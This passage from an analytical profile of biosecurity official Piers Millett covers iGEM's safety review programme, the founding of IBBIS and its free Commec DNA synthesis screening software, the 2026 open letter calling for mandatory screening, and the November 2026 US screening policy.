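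Some teams may also not have declared what they were doing. Millett and colleagues wrote that many teams either do not know the rules or fail to follow them, citing *Implementing adaptive risk management for synthetic biology* (Millett and Alexanian, 2021). Tessa Alexanian, then a safety officer at iGEM, later worked on the DNA screening software at IBBIS. To catch undeclared work, iGEM also reads each team's general project description and public web pages. There is no count of the hazards these checks miss.

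Most of the published evidence comes from the people who ran the programme. The nine people who wrote the 2019 paper all sat on iGEM's safety committee, and Millett and Alexanian were both on iGEM's staff. They were candid about the gene drive failure, and their account of how the system works is probably reliable. But there was no similar competition without such a programme to compare iGEM with, and serious accidents in student laboratories are presumably rare anyway. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the forms and reviews had prevented anything.

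iGEM's detailed records of past projects make better tests possible. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* describes a 2021 survey that asked 49 recent participants and 18 experts to rate the potential for misuse of up to four past projects each. Such a survey can show how much reviewers agree. To find out how much they miss, iGEM could secretly include invented projects with known hazards among those under review and count how many the reviewers flag.

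The case study is most persuasive about why review fails. It warned governments that a biosafety system built around pathogens may overlook a gene drive, and that there are too few gene drive experts to review every project. One well-documented failure is enough to support the first warning. The second matters more for a country than for iGEM, which could ask Esvelt and the Harvard geneticist George Church for advice.

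### Advisory work

Millett also co-founded Biosecure Ltd, a consultancy. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, hosts his slides for a talk on iGEM on its website. They show the firm's name and his address at the firm beside the words "iGEM Project Safety Screening", as does another of his slide decks. This suggests that Biosecure carried out some of the project reviews, though no other document confirms it. If it did, Millett was running a programme that relied on his own firm's work, which would be a further reason to have outsiders test the reviews.

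Millett was a fellow at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, and iGEM (2017) listed that affiliation alongside his job as director of safety. Todd Kuiken worked on the Center's synthetic biology project, sat on the safety committee, and co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the gene drive study.

Millett advised the World Health Organization on research during health emergencies and on new technologies. He also contributed to ISO 35001, the 2019 international standard for managing biological risk in laboratories. Under the standard, laboratories plan their safety measures, check whether they work and keep improving them, much as iGEM tries to do. As with his work for the UN, it is hard to tell how much he contributed, because bodies like these usually publish under their own names.

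His last known project at iGEM was on verifying compliance with the BWC, the treaty he had worked on at the start of his career. In November 2021 the iGEM Foundation received $300,000 over two years for the project, which he would lead, according to Good Ventures' *iGEM — Biological Weapons Convention Verification Project* (2021). Governments had abandoned negotiations on verification twenty years earlier, in the year he joined the UN.

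## Founding director of IBBIS and the case for DNA screening

Millett was still at iGEM in autumn 2022 when NTI chose him to set up IBBIS, a new organisation it had already designed. Margaret Hamburg, Jaime Yassif, Hayley Severance and R. Alta Charo, four current and former NTI experts, had proposed it in the journal *Science and Diplomacy*. According to NTI, they argued that many institutions treated the risks of new biotechnology as a side issue and that no international organisation focused mainly on them. They wanted IBBIS to help research funders, universities and publishers handle dual-use research, and to draft policies for governments.

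IBBIS was set up in stages, so its founding date depends on which stage one counts. NTI originally planned to launch it in late 2022. That autumn NTI announced only Millett's appointment, saying he would work as its consultant until IBBIS became a legal entity. In Manifund's *Continued development of Commec, IBBIS's open source DNA screening tool*, a 2026 funding request, IBBIS dates its founding to 2023, when it received its first grant. The Paris Peace Forum, an annual meeting on global problems, chose IBBIS that year as one of ten projects to support, from a pool of 70, but NTI was still describing it as an organisation it was "helping to establish". NTI (2024) announced the public launch on 15 February 2024, at an event beside the Munich Security Conference.

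IBBIS probably became a Swiss foundation in June 2024. StiftungSchweiz's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) Foundation*, an entry in a directory of Swiss foundations, dates the first notice about IBBIS in the official gazette to 20 June, and such notices usually appear within days of registration. If it was registered that month, Millett had led IBBIS for more than a year and a half before it legally existed.

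At its launch, IBBIS had 13 advisers from 12 countries, including China, India and Pakistan. NTI had raised money from philanthropists to cover IBBIS's initial operating costs. It expected IBBIS to expand beyond DNA screening within three years, perhaps by working with funders and publishers on dual-use research. In 2026, IBBIS's best-documented work was still on DNA orders.

### How screening works

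Biologists often order a particular piece of DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA chemically and ships it. DNA synthesis screening means checking the order and the customer before shipping. Scientists have known for more than two decades how to rebuild some viruses from synthetic DNA, so a company that doesn't screen orders could unknowingly supply part of a dangerous one.

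The biosecurity group Sentinel Bio wrote *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The strategy compares DNA with more than 200 other possible points of control and concludes that none is as promising. A DNA order shows who is buying and what they want to make, whereas an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about what the buyer intends. Also, only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA.

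Software checks the sequence against databases of genetic material from dangerous pathogens and toxins. A match may be innocent, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to order such DNA, so someone at the company has to review the flagged order. Staff may also check the customer by looking up the buyer's institution, publications and any sanctions. iGEM's reviewers did something similar with students' projects, but they already knew who the students were.

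The Common Mechanism, now usually called Commec, is free software for checking ordered sequences. It predates IBBIS and grew out of a paper for an NTI meeting in October 2018 and one of five working groups that NTI set up with its partners in 2019, according to NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis*. NTI's launch announcement described it as a tool for screening both orders and customers, but the software deals with sequences. NTI developed separate resources for customer checks, and IBBIS runs customer screening as a separate project.

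Commec runs offline on a company's own computers, so the company can use it without sending its customers' designs to anyone else. It also suits benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, and three manufacturers of these machines have shown interest. IBBIS released version 2.0 in July 2026. It screens about a hundred times faster than before, needs a far smaller download, and shows users where a flagged pathogen is regulated.

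IBBIS gives the software away because cost discourages companies from screening. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler, 2024) lists the expense of developing screening tools among the main barriers, along with the difficulty of fitting screening into existing business practices and making it work internationally. Screening mostly benefits people other than the company that pays for it. Companies don't expect to supply a bioweapon, and one that screens carefully takes on costs that a careless competitor avoids.

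However, Commec removes only part of the cost of screening, and probably the smaller part. IFP argues that no company in 2026 can credibly claim that checking sequences is too expensive. Checking customers takes more work. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. If costs are similar in ordinary use, cheaper customer checks may now increase adoption more than further improvements to free sequence software would.

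AI also makes the sequence check harder because it can redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software is less likely to detect them. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that two of four recently updated tools reliably detected such designs and that upgrades improved the other two, but that the field still urgently needs other methods.

### Users, standards and money

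IBBIS says companies in the United States, the European Union and China use Commec. It names two Chinese users, the DNA manufacturer Dynegene and the automated laboratory SIAT, but gives no total. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) credits Commec and other low-cost tools with helping screening spread among synthesis companies. This is plausible, but nobody can say how much of the spread is due to Commec without knowing how many users it has and how many of them were already screening with something else.

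IBBIS is trying to reach companies that have not adopted any screening tool. It has hired someone to promote adoption and plans a campaign in China, India, South Korea, South Africa and Brazil. For companies with little computing power, it is testing a version installed on cheap refurbished computers. By the time it applied for funding, it had sent out one of these computers and received five more requests.

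IBBIS also helps develop international standards for screening through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and other groups. Without common standards, two companies can both say they screen while looking for different things. Governments can also cite the standards when they write rules.

Commec has little money for this much work. It began at NTI and then depended on the unrestricted grant that IBBIS received at its founding. IBBIS had never received money specifically for Commec. In 2026 it asked for between $206,000 and $420,500 to fund another year, and the lower figure would cover only one full-time developer, computing and overheads. IBBIS warned that without new money the project would go into "maintenance mode" in November 2026. Tessa Alexanian, who had worked with Millett at iGEM and led Commec from 2024, was also leaving for Sentinel Bio. Manu Shivakumara, an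 engineer on the project, was to take over.

The request also says that Millett leads IBBIS, so he still held the post in the second half of 2026.

### What Millett has argued

Most of the published case for IBBIS comes from NTI or from IBBIS as an organisation. When NTI appointed him, Millett said he hoped IBBIS would be "a resource and partner" for people working in the life sciences. A week after the Munich launch, he told Devex, a news site about international development, that IBBIS planned to work with governments, intergovernmental bodies and companies, many of them developers or users of new technologies (Ravelo, 2024, *New firm to fight biosecurity threats*). In these remarks he described how he wanted to work but said little about what anyone should be forced to do.

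Millett (2023) was more direct in *Safeguard the world's worst pathogens*, published in *Science* that October. He argued that research on the most dangerous pathogens helps the world prepare for pandemics but also risks letting one escape. He thought too few countries assessed the hazards and had procedures to manage them. He cited a count by the Global Biolabs initiative, which found 13 maximum-containment laboratories in 2000 and 69 in 2023, the latter spread across 27 countries.

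The count shows that accidents could happen in more places, but it does not measure how likely one is at any of them, and a new laboratory might be safer than an old one. His main demand, as NTI reports, was that each country with a maximum-containment laboratory plan how it would prevent both accidents and deliberate misuse. That would be reasonable even if there were still only 13.

He also wrote that those countries must have relevant rules and regulations. So even before IBBIS launched its free software, Millett thought the most dangerous work needed more than voluntary good practice.

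There is much less in Millett's own words about AI and biology. IBBIS took part in the AI Action Summit in February 2025, which shows the organisation's interest but not his personal views. The closest thing to a dated statement from him is an open letter from June 2026, and nothing suggests that he wrote it.

### The open letter

The letter asked American legislators to make DNA screening mandatory. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that the letter appeared late on 3 June and that its main organisers were the think tanks Institute for Progress and Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, biologists, former security officials and executives of companies that make DNA. They wanted DNA companies and makers of synthesis machines to check sequences and customers. They also wanted companies to keep records so that investigators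 could trace an order that had passed these checks.

The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities. They called the evidence about the present threat "genuinely mixed", but saw a real possibility that AI would weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. They added that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. This is a sensible argument, since scientists and governments worried about DNA orders long before AI could help anyone in a laboratory.

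A test copy of the letter's website lists "Piers Millet", executive director of IBBIS, among the signatories from the DNA industry, but the list in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) omits him. IBBIS later wrote that it had signed, so the omission is more likely a mistake than a sign that he withdrew.

### Voluntary tools and the companies that do not use them

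IBBIS gives companies voluntary screening tools, and Millett, its head, also calls for a law requiring screening. There are good arguments for both. A company can adopt free software immediately, even in a country whose government has no plans to regulate. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that began screening voluntarily in 2009, has shown that large manufacturers can screen and stay in business. That makes it harder for opponents of a law to argue that screening is impractical.

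A buyer with bad intentions can try to avoid screening by looking for a company that does not do it. IFP says two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough coverage, and that tests of DNA companies have found serious weaknesses. Critics disputed the methods of a 2025 test, and the others IFP cites are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the problem is. A stronger reason to expect a gap is that screening costs a company money and brings it almost no benefit, since there is no known case of anybody using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Wormuth, NTI's chief executive, also signed the letter and wrote that voluntary measures "can leave dangerous gaps".

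IFP does not think every company has to screen. It worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model someone trying to order dangerous DNA. In the model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 per cent makes almost no difference, but the benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent. At 80 per cent, a would-be attacker who cannot tell which companies screen runs a substantial risk of being caught, and may not try. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) repeated 80 per cent as Sentinel Bio's goal for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*.

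The exact number is uncertain because it comes from assumptions about how attackers behave rather than observations of them. IFP cites LoJack in support of its argument. This hidden tracking device reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. But the example doesn't fit IFP's own model, in which low coverage achieves almost nothing. A professional car thief steals many cars and will probably take a tracked one eventually, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once.

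An American law alone would not be enough to reach the 80 per cent target. By IFP's count, 25 per cent of companies making gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33 per cent in China and 11 per cent in the European Union. If every company in all three places screened, coverage would be 69 per cent, so companies elsewhere would have to screen too, whether by law or by choice. An American law and a free tool from Geneva would reach different companies, so Millett had good reason to support both.

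American rules can also affect companies abroad. IFP mentions a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects requirements for access to the American market to spread screening in this way, perhaps without any international agreement. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are pursuing their own rules.

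Compulsory screening also costs money. IFP cites an estimate that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on it, mostly from avoiding the harm of pandemics. That ratio depends on how likely a pandemic from synthetic DNA is, which is about as hard to estimate as the risks in Millett's 2017 paper. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, where established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Executives of the American manufacturer Twist Bioscience signed the letter, and a company that already screens would gain if its competitors had to pay for screening too. AEI argues that uniform standards would instead prevent capture. They are more likely to do so if small companies can meet them with free software.

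### American policy at the end of 2026

The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026, replacing a 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Recipients who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

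The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that also sells to federally funded scientists may decide to screen every order, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to. A future administration could also change the policy without Congress's approval. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, into a law that would cover all suppliers, whoever their customers are. NTI has campaigned for screening for years and created IBBIS partly to promote it, so its support for a law is to be expected, but the gap it describes does result from tying the rules to federal grants.

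The letter's signatories had also suggested that states consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. One signatory argued in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, that rules that differ by state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid, and that the country needs one federal standard with real enforcement.

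The new policy could increase demand for Commec, since suppliers to federally funded scientists will need verified software and small companies will want a cheap option. IBBIS says it is working with American, British and Canadian policymakers to keep available a free tool that meets their requirements. But it expected to run out of money for Commec the same month the White House issued the policy, eleven months before the rules take full effect. Without further development, the software would probably have trouble meeting NIST's standards for long. IBBIS counts only one other free screening tool that is actively maintained, SecureDNA.
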